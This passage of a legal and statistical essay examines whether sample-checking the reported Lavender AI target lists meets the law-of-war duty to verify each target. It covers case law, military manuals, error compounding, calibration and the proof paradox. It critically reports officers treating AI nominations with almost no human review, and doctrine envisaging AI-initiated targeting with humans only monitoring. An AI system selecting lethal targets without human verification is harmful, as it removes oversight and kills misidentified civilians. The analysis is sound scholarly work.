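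Sari finds the same approach in court decisions. In the Strugar case (2005), on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In 2009 the tribunal's appeals chamber rejected Dragomir Milošević's argument that the character of the zones where attacks took place justified them, and held that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

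The decision closest to the Lavender allegation is the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 ruling on targeted killings. The court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army accuses of taking a direct part in hostilities, and said the army bears a heavy burden of proof. An army that treats every member of an armed group as a lawful target would still have to show that a man nominated by software is a member, which is the fact in dispute, even if it replied that the ruling concerns civilians who join in the fighting.

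Under Denmark's military manual, information about a target should be of several types, preferably independent of each other. Reviewers who only reread the phone records that produced a nomination would not meet that standard. Under the American manual, being a man of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack. The Israeli officers who reportedly confirmed only that a person was male also had Lavender's nomination, but their own check established only a fact that is not enough under the American manual.

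The duty to verify continues after a name goes on an approved list. The British manual requires constant review of target lists, since an enemy headquarters, for example, stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The Norwegian manual requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. In guidance on autonomous weapons, the ICRC writes that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". A general approval to act on a system's nominations, like the one the officers described, is such an instruction.

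The British manual places responsibility for precautions on anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. An officer who can reject a nomination therefore shares the duty. If officers had to treat nominations much like orders, as +972 Magazine's sources said, more of the responsibility falls on the commanders who adopted that procedure.

The law requires attackers to make every feasible effort to verify that targets are military objectives, but it does not require them to be right every time. Governments negotiating the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military objectives, because they thought it unrealistic. A list with some wrong names on it is therefore not proof of a violation.

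The rule on doubt is equally flexible. Schmitt and Schauss say an army may sometimes attack despite some doubt, and refuse to set a single threshold. National standards differ. Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, France requires "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

A 90 percent chance that a man is a militant would satisfy the Norwegian standard, if a figure measured on a sample can be applied to one man at all. But it would not show that the officer had made every feasible effort to verify the target. Suppose the officer had time to spend ten minutes comparing the voice on an intercepted call with a recording of the militant. If he attacked without doing so, he would have failed to verify the target, even at 90 percent.

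### What the sample check left out

Verification can fail at any of the four stages Wolf identifies in the use of targeting software: determining the legal status of a class of people, classifying individuals as members of that class, confirming that the person found is the one on the list, and locating the person.

In ordinary combat a soldier rarely needs both classification and identification. He can attack a man in enemy uniform without knowing his name. If he is looking for a particular commander, his superiors have already decided that the commander is a lawful target, so he only has to recognise him. Both steps are necessary when software nominates people from a database.

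Legal writers have mostly illustrated the duty to verify with questions about status, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage. He imagines an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then bombs from too high for its pilots to tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. Care at the first stage would protect nobody if the army could lawfully be careless at the next. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor similarly concluded that commanders must evaluate information about potential targets and also direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations.

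The Israeli sample, as the officers described it, tested only whether the software had classified people correctly. If a militant's phone passes to someone else, the software may nominate the new user by mistake, and a careful sample check could find that error. But the software may also nominate the militant correctly, and officers may then follow the phone to the house of a brother who now has it. The sample check would count that nomination as correct because the man on the list is a militant.

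The location can be wrong even when everything else is right. According to +972 Magazine, a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed man came home. Some of the magazine's sources said the army had bombed houses when the intended man was not inside. He might have been home earlier and gone elsewhere for the night, and nobody had checked again before the strike.

Errors at different stages add up. As an invented example, suppose an army acts on 1,000 nominations. Classification, identification and location are each right 90 percent of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another.

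| Step | Targets still right | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The man belongs to the armed group | 900 | 100 |
| The person found is the man on the list | 810 | 90 |
| He is at the location when the army attacks | 729 | 81 |

Of 1,000 attacks, only 729 would find a member of the group where the army expected him (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). A sample check of the list would estimate the 100 classification mistakes but not the other 171 mistakes. Even if classification were perfect, 190 of the attacks would go wrong.

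The 73 percent figure depends on the errors being independent. Of 1,000 attacks, 900 would be right if the same 100 cases accounted for the mistakes at every step, and 700 would be right if no case involved more than one mistake. The figure also depends on how reliable the later steps are, and no figures for these are public in the Israeli case. If identification and location were each 99 percent reliable, 882 attacks in 1,000 would be right, and the 90 percent measured on the list would be a reasonable estimate.

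The absent man also shows why an attacker must judge proportionality separately for each attack. If an officer expects a strike to kill one fighter and four members of his family, but the fighter has left, the strike kills the family for no military advantage. According to Sari, an attacker cannot assess proportionality without knowing the nature, function, location and immediate surroundings of the actual target. He therefore has to verify the target first. Checking a sample of targets for membership does not show who else is in the house.

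The duty to cancel an attack also depends on fresh information. Sari explains that the drafters of the Protocol gave separate duties to those who carry out attacks because earlier observations might be partly wrong or circumstances might have changed. If nobody looks at the house between the alert and the strike, it can never "become apparent" that the man has gone. The duty to cancel therefore has practical value only because attackers must also keep verifying the target up to the time of attack.

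### Vetting and validation

Established targeting procedures check the evidence about a target separately from the lawfulness of attacking it. In American practice, as Sari describes it, the wider intelligence community vets a proposed target by testing the intelligence and analysis behind it. Validation determines, among other things, whether an attack would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. If a man is nominated from phone records, vetting could reveal that the phone belongs to someone else, while validation would address whether the army may lawfully attack a man with his role.

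Vetting and validation can fail independently. Lawyers may correctly validate an attack on what they have been told is a naval building when it is really a school. This is why optional vetting matters to the strike on the school at Minab. Checking a sample of the software's nominations is like doing one round of vetting, after which officers apply the result to targets that nobody has vetted.

Even a target that has passed both checks needs a further one. Validation is done at a headquarters from a file, and it can happen days or weeks before the attack. Under NATO doctrine, forces must then obtain positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the person or object in front of them is a valid military objective. Sari treats this step as completing verification, but he also cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that an army may formally establish positive identification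 from a single intelligence source that does not reveal whether the target is lawful. For example, a phone signal could show that a listed phone is in a house without showing who is holding it.

The procedure is also shorter for targets that an army cannot locate until just before it attacks. NATO calls this dynamic targeting, and American doctrine published in 2018 acknowledges that such targets may be characterised in less detail. This category seems to include a man who has been on a list for weeks when an alert indicates that he is at home and the army attacks him. The army has had plenty of time to examine his status, but very little to confirm his identity and location.

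The United States has since revised its targeting doctrine, but no version later than 2018 is public. Bloomberg News reviewed the latest revision, approved in April 2026, and The Straits Times carried its report under the title *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The revision describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions, and envisages systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war.

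One passage suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate information about a target. That could strengthen vetting if the platforms collect independent evidence, but not if they all draw on the same outdated database. Bloomberg's account mentions no change to vetting or validation, so it is unclear whether a target proposed in an AI-initiated action would still go through both.

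According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the IDF's official procedure uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase. Later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers, who verify both the factual claims and the lawfulness of an attack. If the IDF followed this procedure for junior militants, the officers were wrong to say that a sample check replaced verification.

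### Can a category or a machine satisfy the duty?

Wolf considers measuring a system's error rate a precaution in itself, and the first one to take when software classifies people by indirect evidence. A commander can then judge whether the method distinguishes fighters from civilians well enough to be lawful at all. If the error rate were extremely high and human reviewers did not correct it, using the method might amount to an indiscriminate attack.

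Knowing the error rate also helps a commander decide which improvements are worth the delay they cause. Suppose better features would halve the errors but postpone the system's use. If 20 in 100 nominations are wrong, the improvement would remove about 10 wrong names from every 100, but if 1 in 100 is wrong, it would remove only 1 from every 200.

On this view, an army that uses such software without testing it may be breaking the law, which is a good legal argument for sample checks. But it doesn't justify using them instead of examining each target, because Wolf also requires feasible precautions at every other stage. Völkerrechtsblog's discussion of Minab similarly concludes that commanders must verify both the target and the reliability of the system that helped select it.

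Wolf accepts that an army can make a single decision that all active members of an armed group are lawful targets. American forces similarly declare a group hostile, after which they may attack its members once they have positively identified them. Soldiers then don't have to argue the legal case for each fighter, but they still have to establish whether a given person is a member. A collective decision is therefore compatible with Sari's insistence on verifying each target.

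There is also disagreement over whether a human must do the verifying. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better.

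Sari also rejects the ICRC's categorical rule. He is writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. The person who launches one knows which category of target it will look for, but cannot examine the specific target because the weapon has not found it yet. The last part of verification must therefore happen after launch. Sari argues that if only humans could lawfully perform it, no such weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept.

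These arguments offer a possible defence of the practice the Israeli officers described. Lavender analysed data about each person it rated, so one could argue that a machine had verified every target individually and that the sample check had shown the machine to be reliable enough. On this view, the lack of human review of each case would not in itself make the practice unlawful.

Sari's conditions make that defence hard to sustain. He would let a machine take over verification completely only if it could verify targets well enough to overcome the legal threshold of doubt, and if the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. If people can feasibly do some of the work with greater confidence than the machine, they must do it, other things being equal. An analyst with independent evidence about who owns a phone would often have that greater confidence. Lavender also did only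 part of the task. It rated people, but identifying and locating a target depended on other systems and later information.

One of Sari's examples, the Israeli Harpy, does a more complete machine verification. The weapon flies to an assigned area and searches for radar signals. It compares any signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives onto a match. According to its manufacturer, it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

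The Harpy uses the same signal to identify a hostile radar and to find it, and it attacks at once. Classification, identification and location therefore happen almost together, and a well-designed test could measure all of them. Tests on a range could still leave out unfamiliar signals or civilian equipment that resembles a military radar. But a good result would reflect the accuracy of an attack much more closely than a good result for a list of names, because somebody still has to find the people on the list.

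### What each check can establish

The table compares a sample check of a target list with verification of an individual target. It assumes that both are done well.

| Question | Sample check of the list | Verification of the target |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the nominations is correct? | Yes, for the list that analysts sampled | No, unless reviewers keep count of their verdicts |
| Is the software accurate enough to use as a source of leads? | Yes, with a suitable comparison | No |
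| Does this man belong to the armed group? | Only if he was in the sample | Yes, as far as the evidence allows |
| Is the evidence about him reliable and up to date? | Only if he was in the sample, and only on that date | Yes |
| Do his role and condition make him a lawful target now? | No | Yes |
| Is the person at this address the man on the list? | No | Yes, through positive identification |
| Is he there at the time of the attack? | No | Yes, if the checks continue until then |
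| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | No | Not by itself, but the proportionality judgement depends on it |

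## Can a group's accuracy figure count as evidence about one person?

An officer who attacks a man because a sample check came out at 90 percent relies on a short argument:

1. About 90 percent of the people on the list are members of the armed group.
2. This man is on the list.
3. Therefore the probability that he is a member is about 90 percent.
4. Therefore the army may treat him as a member.

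Suppose the first two lines are true, so the analysts measured the 90 percent correctly and nothing has changed since. The officer still has to infer from the list's accuracy how likely it is that a particular man on it was correctly nominated, and then decide whether that probability justifies attacking him. Philosophers and statisticians dispute both steps, mostly with examples from insurance, medicine and the courts.

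### From the list to the man

Line 3 is reasonable for someone who knows only that the man is on the list. But he also belongs to narrower groups, such as people rated just above the threshold, civil defence workers or users of second-hand phones, and the share of members in each may be far from 90 percent. The probability that he is a member depends on which group the officer puts him in, which is known as the reference class problem.

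In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek notes that people usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty only for the view that probabilities are frequencies. He argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So an officer can't escape the problem by calling the 90 percent his personal confidence, because he would still have to decide which facts about the man that confidence should reflect.

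Using the narrowest group with reliable figures doesn't always give a single rate for one person, because narrow groups can overlap. Suppose a list has 1,000 names, 900 of them members. Of the 200 men who use second-hand phones, 120 are members (60 percent). Of the 100 who live at a known militant's address, 95 are members. Ten men are in both groups. Between five and ten of them could be members, because the figures don't show how many of the five non-members at the militants' addresses also use second-hand phones. A random sample of 300 names would include only about three of the ten, too few for a reliable rate. Adding more facts shrinks the group further, until it contains only the man himself. Its rate is then either 0 or 100 percent, and the officer can't tell which without already knowing whether he is a member.

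Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, discusses the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can use the death rate of people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and Dawid calls such figures extremely helpful. But the rate would be Sam's own risk only if the insurer had matched him on every relevant characteristic, or knew nothing else relevant about him, and neither is realistic. Medicine has the same difficulty, since valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks (Stern 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

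Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. On his view, the 90 percent describes what the officer knows, and an officer who knew more could properly give the same man a different figure.

### What calibration adds

The best defence of line 3 is that statisticians can test probabilities for individuals in bulk by checking whether they are calibrated. Dawid uses weather forecasts to show that calibration can be a weak test or a strict one.

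Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain is calibrated overall, because it rains on half the days. A second forecaster, who correctly gives 0 or 100 percent each day, is also calibrated. On odd-numbered days alone, it either always rains or never does, so only the second forecaster is still calibrated. In general, the strictest test checks calibration on every set of days that the forecaster's own information could pick out, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

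An officer who gives everyone on the list a 90 percent chance of membership is like a forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance. His estimate is calibrated for the whole list if 900 of the 1,000 people are members, but not for the men with second-hand phones, of whom only 60 percent are members.

Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass the strictest test, their forecasts must grow ever closer as cases accumulate. Group frequencies then almost determine the probabilities for individuals, which is the nearest thing to a solution to the reference class problem. However, a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the test never settles the probability for one person. Also, no method can guarantee in advance that its forecasts will pass.

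The result also depends on the information the forecasters use. If a second forecaster knows more than the first, his probabilities for the people the first put at 90 percent will vary, but they will average 90 percent. Suppose analysts open the files on the 1,000 names and then put 900 of them at 99 percent and 100 at 10 percent. The expected number of members is 901, almost the same as before. An army that attacked everyone on the list would attack about 99 non-members. If it used the files to leave out the 100 doubtful names, it would attack about nine non-members and miss about ten members.

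Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available. An officer who has only the list can fairly say that the man's risk of being a member is 90 percent, but one who could open the file has a poor reason to rely on that figure alone.

Dawid also argues on the other side that judgements based on very detailed knowledge of one person are hard to test, and that professionals are often far too confident in them. For decisions such as parole, he suggests that the law could limit assessors to a few characteristics, so that statisticians can validate the results. An army could similarly prefer a tested rating to an analyst's untested impression. But Dawid adds that a prisoner might appeal because the assessment left out something relevant to his case. A man on a target list doesn't know he is on it, so he can't supply the missing fact.

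### Why an average guarantee doesn't protect each individual

An army might try to avoid choosing a group by demanding software that is reliable for every individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows how little can be promised without assumptions about the data. In its main example, a doctor tells each patient the range in which his blood pressure will fall after treatment. Existing methods can guarantee that 95 percent of these ranges will be right on average for any population, as long as new patients come from the same population as those already studied. But if 5 percent of patients are under 25, the guarantee could hold even if every one of them got a wrong range and everyone else got a right one.

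No method can give a useful 95 percent guarantee for each patient in these conditions. Earlier researchers proved that a method which gave one for every possible population would have to produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient, except where many patients share exactly the same characteristics. This is because a new patient may not exactly match anyone in the data, and unless doctors assume that similar patients respond similarly, his response could be completely different.

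Barber and colleagues then tried a more modest goal, 95 percent reliability in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve it is to require that 99.5 percent of all ranges be right. Only one patient in 200 then gets a wrong range, and even if all of those patients were in the same tenth, 95 percent of that tenth would get right ones. But this makes the ranges much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

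The arithmetic also applies to a target list. If an army wanted every possible tenth of its list to be at least 90 percent correct, and did not know where the errors were, the whole list would have to be at least 99 percent correct. If the list were only 90 percent correct, the errors could fill an entire tenth of it.

A person either is or isn't a member of an armed group, so the useful range would be one for the probability that someone with certain records is a member. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020), Barber proved that without assumptions about the data, this range can't be narrower than a certain width. When people's characteristics vary continuously, a larger sample doesn't reduce that minimum. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) extends the analysis to data with a limited number of distinct profiles. Roughly, the range can't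 become narrow if there are far more profiles than the square of the sample size, but it may if there are far fewer.

For a sample of 300, the square is 90,000. SKYNET's 80 features would allow about 10²⁴ profiles even if each were only a yes or no. A rating from 1 to 100 allows only 100 profiles, so with enough checked cases an army could learn the share of members at each rating. That share would still cover everyone with the same rating, however else they differed.

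These results rule out only guarantees that hold for every possible population. An army can get a stronger guarantee if it assumes that people with similar records have similar chances of being members. It can also have a guarantee for a few groups named in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes continuing work on such compromises. The results also don't limit what an investigation can discover. An analyst who hears a stranger's voice on a militant's phone has learned something about the stranger without any guarantee about people like him.

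### Why courts distrust bare statistics

Even if the man is 90 percent likely to be a member, it doesn't follow that the army may treat him as one. Legal philosophers call a similar gap the proof paradox. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the standard example in 1977. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 100 tickets. They sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. He is 90 percent likely to have got in without paying, and a civil court only has to find a claim more likely than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win.

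The philosopher Ross says psychologists have confirmed this reaction in experiments. Enoch and Fisher write in *Sense and “Sensitivity”* that courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it makes a claim just as probable as evidence about the individual would.

A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and one pellet kills the man. The probability that it was Tice's is 95 percent. Thomson cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 percent or less, but she expects readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder on this evidence.

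Thomson thinks people find the evidence lacking in such cases because it has no causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the cab in an accident looked red to her, the cab's being red would explain why it did. The number of red cabs in town has no such connection with the colour of this one. Statistics can have a causal connection, though. If a firm's workforce differs sharply from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

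One objection is that eyewitnesses are often less reliable than statistics, so a court that insisted on a causal connection could make more mistakes. Thomson accepts that the connection doesn't have to make a claim more probable, and says it is very hard to explain why people want it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise her answer as a requirement that a correct verdict not be just luck.

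Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it lost, but he doesn't know it until he sees the result. If he reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, he does know, even if the chance of a misprint leaves him with the same one-in-a-million doubt. Had his ticket won, the newspaper would very probably have printed its number and he would not have believed that it lost, but the odds would have been the same. The ticket figures at the stadium would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, so a belief based on them is not sensitive.

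Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to sensitivity as a condition of knowledge. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety instead. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against him but remain sceptical that such properties should determine legal policy. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by the three original authors, discusses the danger of what they call knowledge-fetishism, which is valuing knowledge in court for its own sake even when doing so leads to more wrong verdicts.

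Their own justification for the courts' distrust of such figures is practical. A spectator deciding whether to climb the fence knows that his choice will barely change the ticket figures. If courts relied on those figures, he would have no reason to pay.

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a court needs knowledge for a finding, and that knowledge requires ruling out the relevant ways the finding could be wrong. Bare statistics can't rule out the possibility that the person is an exception to the general pattern. She adds a moral reason to take that possibility seriously, since people owe it to one another to consider that an individual may be an exception. But it is hard to explain why a mistaken witness isn't an equally relevant possibility. If it matters morally that the spectator might be one of the few who paid, it seems to matter just as much that the witness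 might have picked the wrong man.

### The case for counting the figure

Opponents of the distinction argue that all evidence is probabilistic and only its strength matters. Enoch and colleagues set out the problem before trying to solve it. A witness who recognises buses correctly 70 percent of the time will be wrong about 30 of every 100 she identifies. A court that believes her accepts the same risk of error as one that relies on the fact that a company owns 70 percent of the buses. Enoch and colleagues add that the reference class problem arguably affects the witness too, since her accuracy might be different at night or at a distance. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that reasons unrelated to accuracy don't straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

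The view that a group's accuracy figure can count as evidence about one person is persuasive in the military case. Suppose an informant who has been right nine times in ten names a man as a militant. Most people would consider that relevant to whether he is one, so it would be odd to ignore a nomination from software with the same record.

A nomination is also better evidence than a seat in the stadium. Being in the crowd has no connection with whether a particular spectator paid, but a man may well call an armed group's commanders because he belongs to it. On Thomson's account, a nomination based on such calls is evidence about him. The sample check then tests the software's reliability, as one might test a witness's. A nomination based mainly on the man's age, sex and neighbourhood would be much more like the ticket figures.

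A nomination can also be sensitive. In the earlier example of a million people, the software nominates only 0.2 percent of non-members, so a typical member would probably not have been on the list if he had never joined. But a man who was given a militant's old phone would be on the list whether he had joined or not. Officers can't tell which kind of man a nominee is without examining his records, and the 90 percent figure is the same for both.

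The comparison with an informant fails at the same point. An officer can ask an informant how he knows, and "I saw him training" deserves more weight than "his cousin is in the group". The officers who reportedly acted on Lavender's lists had the names and the system's accuracy figure, but not the reasons for each nomination.

So the figure is evidence about the man, and for someone with no other information it may be strong evidence. The objection to relying on it is that it leaves out other evidence that somebody could have checked. This is easy to miss in the courtroom examples because their inventors stipulate that no more evidence is available. In another of Thomson's examples, a driver sues a cab company although she didn't see the colour of the cab that ran her off the road and there were no other witnesses. Lavender's nominations, by contrast, came from a database that analysts could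 open.

### Do the courtroom arguments apply in war?

Some of them apply only weakly to attacks on fighters. A court decides whether to hold someone responsible for a past act, and part of the unease about Tice is that he would be punished for a killing he may not have committed. An attack on a fighter depends on his membership or on what he is doing now. It isn't a punishment, and he may have done nothing blameworthy.

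Demanding better evidence also has different consequences in war. If a court rejects the claim against the spectator, the organisers lose the price of a ticket, but soldiers who wait for better evidence may be killed. According to the American law of war manual, quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, the importance of winning often justifies acting on information so limited that doing so "would be considered unreasonable outside armed conflict". Schmitt and Schauss give the example of an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may be an insurgent or may carry a weapon because the area is lawless. Soldiers may sometimes lawfully attack him despite the presumption that he is a civilian.

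This doesn't show that a group's rate is enough. The soldiers are uncertain, but they are looking at this man, his weapon and the direction in which he is walking. Their evidence would probably be different if he were a farmer on his way home, and it can change as they watch. The manual also gives reasons for tolerating limited information, such as that the enemy may be attacking the soldiers as they decide. Those reasons often don't apply to an officer at headquarters who has a man's name and file.

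The incentive argument partly applies here. If people know that an army attacks whoever resembles a militant in its data, a man who leaves an armed group but still calls his old friends gains no safety by leaving. But most civilians do lower their risk by staying out of the group, so the incentive remains, though it is weaker than it would be if the army checked each target carefully.

The courtroom debate matters most when further checking is impossible, because the duty to verify already requires an officer to check when it is feasible. If he can learn nothing more about the man, he has to decide whether a 90 percent chance that the man is a fighter is enough to kill him. A sample check or a perfectly calibrated rating is not enough to decide this, because the decision also depends on the harm if the officer is wrong and the danger of leaving a real fighter alone.

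## Can lack of time or a known error rate justify the practice?

The officers who defended acting on Lavender's lists said that war left no time to examine everyone, that junior militants didn't merit the effort, and that software was more trustworthy than grieving people. They also knew that some of the names were wrong, which raises the question of whether the resulting deaths were mistakes or crimes. The IDF makes none of these arguments, because it says an analyst must examine every target.

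### The time it takes to check a name

An intelligence source told +972 Magazine, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." Lavender listed 37,000 people at its peak, and the table shows how long it would take to review all of them.

| Time per name | Total work | 100 analysts working 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 6.2 days |
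| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 18.5 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 74 days |

The 20-second figure comes from the officer B. The other times are assumptions, because nobody has published how long a proper review took. Even at half an hour per name, the work would have taken 100 analysts two and a half weeks, a heavy burden for an army that had just gone to war.

The army only had to review each person before attacking him, not the whole list before its first strike. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, which is about 430 a day. Many of these were buildings, but even if all of them had been people, 22 analysts could have kept up by spending half an hour on each person, or 86 by spending two hours.

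These figures are optimistic because they assume that the evidence is already available. A new recording of a man's voice may take days to obtain, however many analysts are available. Intelligence staff also had other urgent work, such as warning soldiers about ambushes. Still, the figures suggest that the army could have reviewed far more names if it had assigned more people. The sample check shows that staff could examine several hundred names by hand when commanders wanted them to. The IDF also requires an analyst to examine each target, which implies that it considers this practicable.

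### What "feasible" allows

The law requires only feasible, or practicable, precautions. Wolf interprets a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as a slower operation, greater danger to the attacker's own troops or a lower chance of hitting the target. An army may therefore consider these disadvantages when it decides how much to verify. Some other rules don't allow this weighing. For example, an army may not deliberately attack civilian objects, however useful that would be.

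Suppose analysts spend half an hour on each of 100 nominations, 10 of which are wrong. If they catch eight of the wrong names, they prevent one mistaken attack for every 6.25 hours of work. They may also reject four or five real members, which the army has to count as a military disadvantage. If the analysts only reread the records that misled the software, they may catch just two wrong names, or one for every 25 hours of work. If 99 percent of the list were correct, analysts who caught eight in ten wrong names would need 62.5 hours for each mistaken attack they prevented.

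A high error rate strengthens the case for checking each target. An army that finds its list is 90 percent accurate has learned that checking would prevent many deaths, but the officers say the army treated this result as a reason to stop checking.

Wolf's test doesn't set how many hours of analysts' work a civilian's life is worth, and commanders have some freedom to decide. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, by the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY), calls the duty to verify "high but not absolute" and says that commanders and aircrew must have some discretion over which available resources to use, and how. An army may therefore decide that some analysts are more useful elsewhere. It is much harder to argue that this discretion covers assigning nobody to examine the evidence against thousands of people.

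Human Rights Watch, which calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, argued in June 2026 that feasibility depends on context but is "not infinitely elastic". In its view, an army can't use lack of time as an excuse if it chose an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time to verify targets.

Some of the urgency in Gaza was real. Israel was responding to an attack on its territory, and a militant who survived at home might later fight Israeli soldiers. But the officers also describe pressure from their commanders for more targets. On the days when the army lowered the threshold, it was short of names, so a lack of time can't fully explain why nobody reviewed them.

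The harm that delay would cause also matters. Soldiers under fire may die if they wait for better evidence. But a man the army plans to bomb at home will often be there again the next night, and an analyst could use the extra day to find out whose phone he is carrying.

### Junior men and senior commanders

The source who thought only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time was willing to accept the software's errors about junior militants, including errors that killed civilians.

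An army short of analysts should review nominated commanders first. The officers said that the army had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to reach one senior commander, so a mistake about such a target could be extremely deadly. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong and a half-hour review catches 80 percent of the mistakes. If a strike on a commander kills 101 people and a strike on a junior man kills five, reviewing a commander saves about eight civilian lives on average and reviewing a junior man saves 0.4.

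But there are few commanders. Under the same assumptions, reviewing 10,000 junior names would save 4,000 lives and take 5,000 hours, or five days for 100 analysts. Low rank might justify reviewing these men later, but it would not justify skipping their review.

The duty to verify and the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt also apply to low-ranking targets. Under Wolf's test, a target's importance can count indirectly, through the military disadvantage of delay. An army loses more when a senior commander escapes than when a foot soldier does, so the test could justify less checking for commanders, which is the opposite of what the source proposed. There was also more doubt about junior men, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

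The source's argument is also hard to reconcile with the reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, when the army had previously allowed none for low-ranking militants. The proportionality rule permits such deaths only if the military advantage is great enough. If killing a junior operative is important enough to justify 15 civilian deaths, it is hard to see why confirming that he is a militant isn't worth half an hour.

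Similar reasoning affected the choice of weapons. According to the officers, the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, and one of them, C., attributed this to a shortage of precision bombs. The committee's report says that a commander choosing between weapons may consider stocks, likely future needs and the risk to his own forces, so saving precision bombs can be legitimate. But unguided bombs can destroy a whole building, and the army would have been using them on the people whose identity it had checked least.

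### Software and the grieving soldier

B. told +972 Magazine that he preferred the statistical approach to a grieving soldier's judgement because the machine "did it coldly". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar argument for autonomous weapon systems (AWS), pointing out that anger and bias affect human decisions about targets and that soldiers may hold on to a first impression too long.

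Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody can show that machines make fewer. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should wrongly nominate more people than human analysts do. Both can be right, since software may make fewer errors in a particular case even if nobody has shown it.

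A fair test would compare methods that an army could use. One group of analysts could build cases as they did before the war, a second could review nominations with the software's help, and a third could confirm only that each person was male. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced a name would then judge it using independent evidence. They would need about 430 names from each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a list that is 90 percent correct and one that is 95 percent correct. They would also have to record how many real members each method missed and how long it took.

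The public accounts of Lavender describe no test comparing the system alone, analysts alone, and the two together. An American test of Project Maven made a similar comparison for objects in images, and analysts working with the software did better than either alone. B.'s comparison leaves out the option of combining a machine unaffected by emotion with a person who can notice its mistakes.

Lavender also left grieving people in the process, since people in the same army decided who counted as an operative, where to set the threshold and how many civilians they were willing to kill. Bo argues that human choices shape a system throughout its development and use, for example when workers label its training data. Anger may therefore affect thousands of nominations through a single setting, rather than only the cases one soldier handles.

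Bo also cites research on medical errors showing that people tolerate fewer mistakes from AI than from humans. That could be a harmful prejudice, because civilians would be safer if an army used software that made fewer mistakes than its analysts. But that argument requires a measured error rate for the analysts, and the 90 percent figure covers only the software.

### Mistake or recklessness

Whether a wrongful killing is a war crime depends largely on the attacker's state of mind (mens rea). Bo discusses Heller's example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle believing it is an enemy tank, and who has made a mistake but committed no crime. An officer who attacked a wrongly nominated man could also say he believed the man was a militant, and the 90 percent figure gave him some reason to believe it. But the officer knew in advance that roughly one in ten such beliefs would be false.

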